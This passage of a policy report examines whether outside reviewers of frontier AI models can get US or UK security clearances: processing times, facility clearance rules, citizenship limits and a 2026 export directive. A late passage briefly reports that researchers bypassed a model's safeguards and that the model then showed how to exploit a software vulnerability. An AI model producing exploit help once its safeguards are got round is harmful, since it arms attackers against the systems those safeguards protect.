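The government keeps checking people after it clears them. It used to reinvestigate them about every five years, but at the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting. This means computers search criminal, financial and other records and flag anything new for a human to examine. Cleared people must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, which can be tedious for an academic.

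The growing number of alerts has created a new source of delay. Czyz (2026), testifying to Congress for GAO in *Personnel Vetting*, said that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. Contractors complained to DCSA that it sets no reliable deadline for resolving alerts, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. An open alert can stop a person from moving to a new contract, even if they are still doing trusted work on the old one. A reviewer who moves between developers could therefore be delayed even years after getting cleared.

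### Current US processing times

Most outside reviewers would be neither soldiers nor officials, so the figures for contractors' employees are the best guide to how long their clearances would take. A DCSA official presented the latest figures after the April–June quarter of 2026, and ClearanceJobs reported them. A first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance took 197 days, with 21, 59 and 117 days for the same stages.

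These averages include every case. Until recently, officials counted only the fastest 90%, a method Congress set in 2004. By that older measure, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance and 156 for Secret in October to December 2025. The rise to 243 and 197 days therefore doesn't show that the system got slower.

| Cases | Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
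|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, latest 2026 figures | Whole process, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractors, October–December 2025 | Whole process, fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, January–March 2026 | Whole process, fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole government, official target | Whole process | 40 days | 75 days |
| DCSA investigations, April–June 2026 | Investigation only, all cases | 57 days | 82 days |

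The process has sped up across the government. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Top Secret figure fell from 220 days in July to September 2025 to 148 in January to March 2026, still about twice the target. The backlog of investigations fell from 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026, then rose to 121,000 by June because of higher demand and investigations prompted by continuous vetting alerts. The council calls the increase "concerning", since a larger backlog tends to slow later cases.

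New staff at government agencies have to wait too. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reported on September 9 that about 250 people whom the cybersecurity agency CISA had screened and hired were still waiting for clearances. The agency had lost about a third of its staff and urgently needed replacements. CISA also helps develop the classified AI benchmark under Executive Order 14409, so the delays affect the government's own capacity for this work. The figure does not show how long they had been waiting.

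DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) quotes an official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. The claim in the title can hold at most for particular checks or easy cases, because Top Secret investigations still averaged 82 days that quarter. For contractors, adjudication takes longer than investigation, so even if investigations were instant, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days at the current pace.

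Automated adjudication might therefore save more time. A service called eVetting uses software to decide less complex cases without manual review, which the council says gets people to work weeks sooner. By June 2026, 39 of a targeted 68 agencies had adopted it. But researchers with many foreign contacts may gain less than other applicants, because their cases are unlikely to count as simple.

The reforms also depend on a new computer system that the Defense Department expected to finish in 2019. Czyz told Congress that the department now aims to finish it by the end of fiscal year 2027 and plans to spend $2.2 billion on top of the $2.4 billion it had already spent on the new system and the old ones it replaces.

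### Errors in the official statistics

These figures may be unreliable. GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, together 63% of the total. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50%.

The timing statistics were worse, with 36 of 42 inaccurate. Most of the errors came from one mistake at DCSA. The agency was supposed to remove the slowest 10% of cases, measured from start to finish, and then average the time for each phase across the remaining cases. But it also removed the slowest 10% within each phase. For example, a case with a quick investigation and a slow adjudication could be among the fastest 90% overall and so belong in every average, but DCSA would have dropped it from the adjudication figures.

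The mistake made the process look faster than it was. For one agency, the reported time to start a case was 28 days when it should have been 36. The Defense Department appeared to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed. Because DCSA handles most cases, the mistake affected the timing figures for 95% of completed clearances. The government gave understated times to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024. The figures also left out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms, which could be as much as 15 days.

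The 63% figure comes from seven agencies that GAO did not choose at random, although they report on over 90% of people with clearances. GAO also counted small discrepancies as errors, such as a report of 34 new cases when the agency's records showed 38. But it compared the statistics only with the agencies' own case records, so it would have missed any mistakes in those records.

DCSA says it corrected its method from the start of fiscal year 2025, and the switch to counting all cases removes the step where the mistake happened. But in July 2026 GAO still listed the reliability of the data as an issue that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance process, had not addressed.

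The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile. For the same quarter, the council's main report gives DCSA's backlog as 121,000 cases and its supplement gives it as over 152,000. They also give different investigation times and targets. Perhaps they count different kinds of cases or use different dates, but the council does not explain. Jones points out in *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a recruitment company's blog, that the council changed without comment its Secret figure for October to December 2025 from 104 days to 92.

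Even if these numbers are off by 20% either way, the average contractor's Top Secret clearance takes between six and ten months, which is far too slow for someone who starts the process when a new model appears.

### Vetting times in Britain

British reviewers would go through UK Security Vetting (UKSV), which handles most government clearances. The process resembles the American one. For SC, the British clearance for Secret material, the applicant fills in a questionnaire and officials then check criminal, credit and Security Service (MI5) records. DV, the clearance for Top Secret material, adds a long personal interview, inquiries with people who know the applicant, and a closer look at the applicant's finances.

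The government does not publish how long clearance takes. In late 2025 a member of Parliament asked what share of SC checks had finished within 25 days in each of the past six months. In a written reply, *Government Departments*, the minister gave no percentage and said only that UKSV was meeting its agreed targets (Jarvis, 2025). In April 2026 the minister was asked for the longest wait in the past two years. In the reply, *Defence*, he refused to give it, saying that detailed performance data could harm national security (Jarvis, 2026).

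The last detailed public figures date from a crisis that has since eased. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) that UKSV aimed to finish 85% of SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. In April 2022 it finished only 7% of DV cases on time, and in September only 15% of cases for SC and the similar Counter-Terrorist Check. By November these rates had recovered to 54% and 36%, but DV renewals were taking an average of 255 days. Departments could ask for faster handling of up to 3% of their requests, and UKSV came closer to its target for those.

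UKSV hired more staff in 2023 and prioritised new DV cases, then SC cases. By April 2024 both were back within the agreed times, according to a government answer republished by Parallel Parliament. If the old targets still apply, a typical SC check takes less than a month and a DV check about three months or less, both well below the American figures. But ministers and departments review the targets regularly, and the public cannot tell whether they have changed.

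Australia, a close ally of Britain, is more open about clearance times. AGSVA (2026), the country's vetting agency, publishes its times online next to its targets. In late November, its average for Negative Vetting 1, the clearance for access to Secret material, was 70 days over the previous 12 months, exactly on target. Publishing a similar table seems unlikely to endanger Britain.

### A 30-day window

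Suppose a US agency gets early access to a covered frontier model for 30 days, the maximum under Executive Order 14409, and wants an outside biologist to help with the classified part of the testing. She works for a contractor that has the necessary facility clearance, but she has never had a personal clearance. Access begins on January 4, 2027, her employer starts her case the same day, and every step takes the current average time.

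| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 4 | The window opens and her employer starts the case |
| January 24 | The investigation begins |
| February 3 | The window closes |
| May 1 | The investigation ends |
| September 4 | She receives her Top Secret clearance |

She gets her clearance seven months too late. She can still examine the model, but by then it may have been in public use for months. New models arrive every few weeks, so she would probably miss several others too.

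No realistic improvement in speed would solve this. Even if the government met its 75-day target, the clearance would arrive on March 20, more than six weeks after the window closed. DCSA's priority service costs $6,361 instead of the usual $5,890, but it speeds up only the investigation, which is 40% of the wait. A Secret clearance would take until July. An interim decision at the recent average of 24 days would leave her six days to do the work, if an interim clearance covered the material.

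To be ready on January 4, she would have had to start by May 6, 2026, nearly a month before the president signed the order.

### Clearing a pool in advance

The government could clear people before anyone knows which model they will review. It could keep a standing pool of, say, 50 biologists, security researchers and machine learning experts, and call on a few whenever a developer submits a model. The eight-month wait for a clearance would hardly matter after the first year.

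Vetting a pool of 50 experts is cheap. At DCSA's prices for agencies outside the Defense Department, 50 Top Secret investigations cost $294,500, and inquiries abroad for every member would add $49,500. Continuous vetting costs $83.40 per person each year, or $4,170 for the pool. The five-year total is about $365,000, plus the salaries of the agency's own adjudicators. A Secret investigation costs only $455, but a Secret clearance would not give access to Top Secret material.

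Members' time would cost far more. Good AI researchers are busy, and someone who must be available at a few days' notice will usually expect a retainer. If each member reserved 20 days a year at $1,000 a day, the pool would cost $1 million a year even if it tested no models. Members would also need security training and a secure place to work, and would have to report their foreign travel and contacts even in years when nobody called on them.

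US industrial security regulations are a more awkward problem than the money. They forbid contractors from requesting clearances just to build "pools" of cleared employees. Contractors must limit requests to the people they need for their work, so a nonprofit that reviews AI models could not clear its whole staff just in case a classified job came along.

A government agency could avoid this by giving the reviewers a continuing task. It could appoint them as part-time advisers or sign a standing contract for regular model testing, so that each reviewer has a real need for access from the start. One precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. Many have clearances, and the group spends part of each summer on problems that agencies bring to it. A similar group for AI would still need an agency willing to sponsor it.

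The quickest way to fill such a pool would be to recruit people who have clearances or recently had them. When a cleared person changes jobs within the Defense Department, officials now take about two days to accept the existing clearance, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which has no comparable figure for the rest of the government. Under the new vetting rules, people have to repeat initial vetting only if they have been away from government work for more than five years. Recruiting this way would favour former officials and defence contractors over the academics and nonprofit staff who do much of today's outside testing.

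The pool would also need spare members. If one of the few people who understood both virology and language models left in January, a replacement without a clearance would not be ready until September.

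## Facility clearances for nonprofit and university reviewers

The biologist in the 30-day example worked for a contractor that already had a facility clearance, which a small evaluation nonprofit or a university may not have. A facility clearance is the government's decision that an organisation may have access to classified information. It mostly concerns the organisation and the people who control it, not the building. The main rule is *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. It bars a contractor and its employees from classified information until the government has cleared the contractor itself. A nonprofit without a facility clearance therefore can't take on a classified evaluation, even if all ten of its researchers have Top Secret clearances.

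An employer needs its own clearance because it directs its staff, keeps their notes and runs their computers. If a foreign government controlled the employer, a loyal employee could give away secrets by filing a report with the boss. The rules apply well beyond arms manufacturers. A Defense Department notice in the Federal Register (2020) includes organisations with government grants or licences in its definition of contractors.

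### The sponsor and the contract

An organisation can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the organisation must need access to classified information to meet a legitimate US or foreign government requirement. Sponsorship can begin at the bidding stage if bidders need access to classified information to write their proposals.

Many AI reviewers would not get past the sponsorship requirement. A nonprofit that audits Anthropic's models under a contract with Anthropic is meeting a company's requirement rather than a government one, even if the audit is about biological weapons. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a blog post from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, lists the lack of an obvious need for classified access among the five main reasons sponsorship requests are rejected. A developer with its own facility clearance and a classified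 government contract could sponsor the nonprofit as a subcontractor, but the nonprofit's access would then depend on the company it was reviewing.

The nonprofit also can't win an agency's contract and leave the classified work to a cleared subcontractor. The main contractor needs a facility clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even if its own staff never see anything classified.

A facility clearance would also be of little use for winning business from AI companies, because the rule forbids contractors to use it in advertising or promotion.

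### Managers and security officers

The organisation must have a senior manager, a facility security officer and an official who runs its insider threat programme. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, another section of the eCFR, requires all of them to hold clearances at the same level as the organisation's and, except in unusual cases, to be US citizens. One employee can fill more than one of these roles, which helps a small nonprofit. The senior manager remains accountable for the facility and can't delegate that responsibility.

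The organisation must also list anyone else who can influence its management, such as board members. The government can either require these people to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person's position would not let them harm the classified work. A board could easily affirm this of one trustee among twelve, but would struggle to affirm it of a founder who sets the research agenda.

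Once cleared, an organisation must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the result. Government inspectors also visit, sometimes without notice, and can ask for personnel files during an investigation. They check how the organisation protects secrets and don't judge its conclusions, but a group that values its independence from government may still find this intrusive.

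### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Officials next ask whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the organisation in a way that could expose classified information or damage classified work. The organisation answers a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, and officials weigh its answers alongside factors such as the sensitivity of the information and any record of espionage against the United States.

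Many of the standard remedies are for companies with foreign shareholders. Under a voting trust, for example, the foreign owner hands its shares to cleared US citizens, who vote them independently. A nonprofit normally has no shareholders, so it would probably need the remedies for other foreign influence. The eCFR lists ending contracts with foreign interests, reducing or diversifying foreign income, showing that the organisation could survive without that income, and separating the part that does classified work. It sets no percentage at which foreign income becomes unacceptable.

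Even filling in the form can be slow. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), industry representative Jane Dinkel complained that a question on agreements with foreign persons is so broad that companies spend months collecting details of irrelevant arrangements. An evaluation nonprofit with a UK AISI contract or a grant from a European foundation would have agreements to report.

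Organizations that turn down classified work may soon face this review of foreign ownership, control, or influence anyway. Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the Defense Department proposed in May to extend the review to unclassified contracts, including some commercial ones. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026), was open for public comment until July 6. The 2019 law behind it covers contracts worth more than $5 million, so many small evaluation contracts would probably be exempt.

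### Rooms and computers

An organisation with a facility clearance can keep classified documents only if the government has separately approved its storage arrangements. Without that approval, its cleared staff can still read documents at an agency or another contractor's site.

An organisation that wants its own storage needs approved safes or secure rooms. Material in intelligence compartments requires a specially built room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Industry representatives said at the Information Security Oversight Office's March 2026 meeting that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. Since January, contractors that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own "open storage" areas, where documents can stay outside a safe.

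Computers used for classified work need separate approval, which takes DCSA an average of 64 days. This requirement could seriously limit AI testing. A reviewer who wants to put classified questions to a large model needs an approved system with enough computing power to run it, and a laptop kept in a safe isn't powerful enough.

The government doesn't charge for a facility clearance, but the organisation has to pay for security staff, training, rooms and equipment. These costs vary with the site, and I can't be sure of a typical total. Industry representatives warned that a new government tool for assessing the risk of electronic eavesdropping was rating almost every case "high risk", which forces companies to spend heavily on refitting buildings. Delays also cost money. A Defense Department official said that an Air Force pilot programme had cut the time needed to admit contractors to intelligence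 compartments by 60–80%, and had recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

Small organisations may soon be able to rent the rooms and computers they need for classified work. Congress has created a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems. They would still need a sponsor, cleared managers and a satisfactory foreign ownership review.

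### How long a facility clearance takes

The most recent official average wait for a facility clearance dates from 2020, when Mudd, Johns and Wagner put it at 180 days in *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance*, a DCSA briefing for small businesses. They also warned that resolving foreign influence could take about a year. Personal clearances then averaged 80 days for Top Secret and 56 for Secret, less than a third of contractors' current waits. The methods of counting may differ, but the increase matters because slow clearances for managers delay the whole organisation's clearance (DCSA, 2023). A nonprofit whose managers start without clearances can therefore expect to wait more than 180 days, unless DCSA uses its discretion to grant an interim facility clearance.

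Mistakes in the paperwork add to the wait. A legal alert on JD Supra, citing DCSA's figures, reported that the agency rejected more than half of sponsorship packages and 70% of packages for new or upgraded clearances. Packages for new or upgraded clearances went through an average of 2.5 rounds. Large contractors have staff who know the forms, but a nonprofit would be learning them for the first time.

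DCSA wants to work much faster. Its strategic plan, published in June (DCSA 2026), sets targets of vetting 90% of organisations within 14 days of receiving their package and putting any foreign ownership remedy in place within 45 days on average. The 14-day target can't realistically include personal clearances for managers who have never had one.

### A nonprofit with foreign donors

Suppose a California nonprofit has 12 staff and a Canadian executive director. It gets 40% of its income from a British foundation, and its researchers work from home in three countries. A US agency wants the nonprofit to run a biology test based on classified intelligence.

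| Step | Result | What the nonprofit could change |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and classified contract | Passes, because the agency wants the work | Nothing |
| US organisation | Passes | Nothing |
| Cleared senior manager | Fails | Appoint a US citizen to run it |
| Foreign influence | Doubtful | Find more American donors or build up reserves |
| Room and computers | Fails | Rent space or work at the agency |

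The organisation would fail at the first step without the agency's interest. If the agency is interested, the first definite obstacle is the director, because the board can't honestly exclude her from influence over the classified work while she runs the organisation. An exclusion would probably be enough if she were only one member of a large board.

The British money is harder to judge. The foundation does not own the nonprofit, but it pays 40% of the bills and could threaten to stop. The nonprofit would have a better case if the grant gave the foundation no say over its research and it had enough savings to operate for two years without the grant.

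Staff in the United States could travel to a secure site, but those abroad would probably have to leave the classified work to their colleagues. According to the minutes, contractors increasingly use government-approved kits to reach a Secret network from home, but an industry representative raised this as a security risk, so a new nonprofit shouldn't count on it.

The nonprofit could instead set up a US subsidiary with an American manager, its own board and American funding. The government usually wants to clear the parent first, but the rules allow it to exclude the parent when the subsidiary does all the classified work, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. Officials would still consider the parent's foreign ties. The director and most of the nonprofit's scientists could not read the subsidiary's classified findings, so the nonprofit's most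 experienced people might be unable to check them.

An agency can also request a limited facility clearance for a nonprofit, covering one narrowly defined contract. The agency must show a compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the nonprofit must still meet the other requirements. This might suit an urgent test that only one organisation knows how to run, but it is a poor basis for regular reviewing.

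### A university that forbids secret research

A university may find a facility clearance hard to reconcile with its own principles. Some universities forbid secret research on campus because students and colleagues can't examine it. Stanford gave up the Stanford Research Institute in 1970 after protests over the institute's military work, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, away from the main campus.

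A university that bans classified research can't accept the work that would justify a sponsor's request for a facility clearance, so the process stops before anyone looks at its managers or donors. If a university allows classified source material but insists on free publication, the conflict comes later. Its researchers could read the classified questions for a biology test, but they would need the government's approval to publish anything that revealed them.

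The university could change its rules, perhaps only for a separate laboratory. Campus researchers could also design a test with harmless substitute questions and publish the method, and cleared staff elsewhere could run it with the classified questions. Nobody on campus would need a clearance, but the researchers could not check whether the method had worked on the classified questions.

Universities willing to do classified work also face an awkward process. Dinkel urged DCSA to reconsider how it analyses their structure, because they don't operate like companies. A university may have dozens of trustees and hundreds of foreign research agreements, most of them unrelated to the proposed contract.

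### Using another organisation's clearance

A reviewer can avoid some of these problems by becoming a consultant to a cleared contractor. Under federal rules in the eCFR, a consultant counts as the contractor's employee for security purposes and can read classified material only on the contractor's premises or on authorised visits. This could work well for a professor whose university bans classified research on campus but permits private consulting. However, the consultant's services must be for the contractor's own use, so the contractor would normally decide what to study and who receives the report. A contractor that also wants business from the AI developer might not welcome harsh findings. A reviewer's nonprofit would have no access, and the reviewer couldn't discuss the classified parts with colleagues there.

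An agency can also hire an outside expert directly as a "special government employee", who can serve for up to 130 days in a year, paid or unpaid, and keep another job. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. In both cases the person works as part of the government, so their own employer doesn't need a facility clearance. Federal conflict-of-interest laws also apply, which gives good protection against pressure from AI companies. But the review is the government's, because the agency chooses the questions and controls the report.

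A nonprofit gives up less if its reviewers work in a government building. It keeps its staff and its contract, and follows the host agency's security procedures. It still needs a facility clearance, because working in the agency's building doesn't show who controls the nonprofit. The host also decides when reviewers can enter, which computers they can use and what notes they can take away. These controls matter most if the reviewers are examining the host's own benchmark.

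### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 to use organisations that already have secure buildings and cleared staff. These are federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits run for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate some of them as third-party assessors under Executive Order 14409. The candidates it names are:

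- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres would assess models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. According to the proposal, another layer of assessment would take time and money, but this should be manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts.

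The main argument for the centres is that they don't rely on money from the companies whose models they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. Many current evaluators can't offer the same assurance.

These centres are much less independent of the government. The proposal is meant to provide an outside check on the NSA, which is both author and judge of the classified benchmark. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre's staff would be checking the work of their main customer. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better choice for reviewing the benchmark, though still not fully independent.

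A centre could also bring in academics and nonprofit staff as consultants. They would add outside expertise, but the centre would control their access and the final text.

### The reserve of AI experts

The government has begun work on its own group of outside experts. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The October 3 deadline was for starting work, not for having the reserve ready. The memorandum doesn't set the reserve's size or membership criteria, or give it any role in reviewing developers' safety evidence for the public.

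The first details came out on December 1, when the agency briefly posted a draft recruitment page at scout.gov. A spokesperson confirmed that staff had posted it in error. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, recounts a report by The Washington Sun, which had obtained screenshots. Members would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, including on where advanced models are reliable and "where they fail". They would need US citizenship and security clearances, and would probably become special government employees.

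The draft page apparently left open whether applicants must already have clearances. If they must, the reserve will draw on the small group of AI experts who have them, without enlarging it. If the government plans to clear new members, it should start soon, since nobody can get a first clearance during an emergency.

The conflict-of-interest rules are also unfinished. Officials said members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That clearly covers an OpenAI engineer asked about an OpenAI model, but it is less clear how it applies to an employee of METR, which doesn't build models and depends on developers for access to them. A strict rule could exclude many of the people who know the models best, while a loose one could let them judge companies whose goodwill they need. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said the government had tried such arrangements before and found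 them difficult.

Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called temporary advisers a "band aid" and argued that agencies need skilled staff of their own. A reserve can supply a virologist or a cryptographer for a few weeks, but permanent staff must know when to call one and be able to understand the advice.

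## Citizenship rules and the supply of clearable machine learning experts

Members of the AI reserve would need US citizenship because the United States gives clearances only to its own citizens. AI companies hire from all over the world, and many of the people who understand frontier models best grew up abroad. A government that relied on cleared reviewers would have fewer experts to choose from.

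### The US rule and its exception

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) reserves clearances for US citizens whose history shows loyalty, honesty, discretion and freedom from "conflicting allegiances". It applies to an agency's consultants, contractors and grant recipients as well as its officials. Permanent residents (green card holders) are not citizens, so they can't get a clearance even after living in the country for 20 years.

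The order makes a narrow exception for non-citizens with special expertise. An agency with compelling reasons can give such a person limited access for a specific project. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life, and the person can't see information classified at a higher level than the US government would release to their home country. Only the agency's head or its senior security official can waive these conditions.

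For contractors' employees, this exception is a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). The eCFR allows one only if a specific government contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no "cleared or clearable" citizen is readily available. The word "clearable" could make this condition hard to meet, since an official might refuse an LAA because a citizen with similar skills could be cleared instead.

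DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the procedure for getting a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). The employer must first get either an official decision that the government can disclose the information to the person or an export licence from the State Department. The official in charge of the contract must endorse the request, and the employer must have an approved plan for controlling the person's access. The person then goes through the much more expensive investigation used for Top Secret clearances, although an LAA never gives access to anything above Secret. The authorization ends with the project, and DCSA treats any access to classified information outside its scope as a security breach.

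The eCFR also excludes whole categories of information from LAAs, including most of what an AI reviewer would want a clearance for.

| Task | Could an LAA cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's answers on nuclear weapon design | No | The answers may contain Restricted Data |
| Running a biology test based on a classified intelligence report | No | The test contains intelligence information |
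| Checking the NSA's cyber benchmark | Very unlikely | It probably draws on intelligence |
| Testing a model on a Secret military network | Possibly | The person's home country must be allowed to see the information |

Non-citizens can't get interim access either. A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) might help a British engineer on a long defence project, but it is almost useless for a 30-day review of a new model.

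### Citizens with foreign ties

Naturalised citizens are eligible on the same terms as people born in the United States, and the order forbids discrimination by national origin. Dual citizens are eligible too. Tully Legal's *Security Clearance Issues for Dual Citizens*, a law firm's guide, explains that they no longer have to give up their foreign passports. They can also read documents marked NOFORN, which the government withholds from foreign nationals.

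Foreign ties can still lead to a refusal. ClearanceJobs' *Guideline C and Security Clearances* (2026) explains that under the guideline on foreign preference, adjudicators care more about a person's actions than about foreign birth, property or family. The guideline on foreign influence can be harder to satisfy because it concerns what other people might do. For example, a foreign government might threaten a researcher's parents, and she couldn't prevent that by renouncing her foreign passport.

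Foreman (2026), an administrative judge who hears contractors' clearance cases, found no sign that an applicant preferred a foreign country but denied the clearance in February 2026 because of foreign influence. The applicant had applied in September 2023 and waited almost two years for the government to set out its concerns.

Ties to China seem to hurt an applicant's chances of clearance the most. Bloomberg's *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* analysed more than 26,000 clearance decisions on federal contractors. From 2000 to 2009, officials refused 44% of applicants with ties to China, the same share as for those with ties to other countries. From 2010 on, the refusal rate for applicants with ties to China rose to 61%.

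These were probably contested cases, because the refusal rate for all applicants is far lower. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, calculates that only 0.22% of the 836,461 cases the Defense Department's adjudicators closed in fiscal year 2021 ended in refusal or revocation. That figure probably understates the risk for clearance applicants, since it also covers routine decisions unrelated to clearances. The CIA's rate six years earlier was 8.5%. An applicant with a cousin in Shanghai therefore faces less than a 61% chance of refusal overall, but the odds are poor if officials object and the case goes to a judge.

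Britain has no general rule that only citizens can hold a clearance. Officials care more about how long a person has lived in the country, because they need records to check, and they usually expect about five years for SC and ten for DV, with some flexibility. Employers can reserve sensitive posts for British citizens, and the intelligence agencies do. A German researcher who has worked in London since 2019 could well get SC, but could still be ineligible for an American clearance after the same time in San Francisco.

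### Birthplace, education and citizenship

Most available figures on top AI researchers cover where they were born or studied, which is a poor guide to citizenship. Someone born in Seoul or educated at Oxford may be a US citizen.

The most relevant figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Khawam and Schnabel cite it in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on the legal site Just Security. Kraus (2025) collects several other figures in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*.

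| Group | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI researchers in the US, July 2023 (CSET) | Born or educated abroad | About 70% |
| Elite AI researchers (estimates Kraus cites) | First degree from outside the US | About 72% |
| US companies on Forbes' list of 50 promising AI start-ups (Institute for Progress) | At least one immigrant co-founder | 60% |
| People earning US doctorates in AI-related fields (Kraus) | Not US citizens | More than half |

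Khawam and Schnabel also cite MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which counts authors at leading AI conferences as top researchers and the country of their first degree as their country of origin. In the latest figures they give, 38% had studied in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These researchers would have the hardest time getting a US clearance, even after becoming citizens.

Only the figure on doctorates measures citizenship, and it describes people at graduation. Many graduates stay and later become citizens, which normally takes at least five years as a permanent resident. The share of leading researchers who are not citizens is therefore probably well below 70%, but none of these studies shows how far below.

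### An estimate of the pool

The government publishes totals of clearance holders by level and type of employer, not by field, so the totals don't show how many holders understand machine learning. A rough estimate can still show what limits the supply.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in the United States have the skills to evaluate a frontier model. Some are not citizens, others would refuse the conditions that come with a clearance, and the government would turn a few down.

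| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified evaluators | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumption |
| US citizens | 30% | 50% | 65% | CSET's 70%, assuming that none, about 30% or half of that group are citizens |
| Willing to accept the conditions | 10% | 30% | 60% | Assumption |
| Granted a clearance | 70% | 90% | 99% | High figure from the Defense Department's low refusal rate; the others are assumptions |
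| Clearable pool | 21 | 135 | 386 | Product of the four inputs |

Of the three percentages, willingness affects the estimate most. With the other two at their middle values, raising willingness from 10% to 60% increases the pool from 45 people to 270. Varying the citizen share across its range moves the pool only from 81 to 176, and varying the approval rate moves it from 105 to 149. The estimate also depends on the initial guess at the number of qualified evaluators. If there are only 300, the middle estimate drops to about 40.

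CSET studied leading researchers, but many evaluators are biologists, security specialists or former officials, who may be more likely to be citizens. If so, the citizenship rule excludes a smaller share of evaluators than the table suggests.

The middle estimate would be enough to fill the standing pool of 50 experts, but the low one would not. Even 135 people could leave gaps in particular subjects. If one in ten knew enough virology to judge a biology test, about 13 people would qualify, and some of them would be on holiday or working for the company under review.

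A government can also raise experts' willingness to seek clearance more easily than it can change their nationality. It could pay reviewers more, promise quick decisions on what they may publish, and require less reporting of routine foreign travel.

### The June 2026 licence requirement

The export-control directive that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 restricted access by nationality. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US companies from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of Executive Order 14409, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security. President Trump's June 5 memorandum, NSPM-11, seemed to take a different approach by directing agencies to help AI companies with "personnel vetting".

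Anthropic released the two models on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The US government, UK AISI and private groups helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

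Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, showed how to exploit one. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the directive as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere, including foreign persons on its own staff in the United States.

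Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company cut off Americans as well because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Relations were already bad, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

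#### Who counted as foreign

The restriction relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents. Had Fable been available during the restrictions, an Indian engineer with a green card could therefore lawfully have used it, but one on a temporary work visa could not. Neither engineer could have held a clearance.

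Among outside reviewers, the restriction covered UK AISI, which had helped test Fable before launch, and anyone at METR on a US work visa.

#### Whether the letter was lawful

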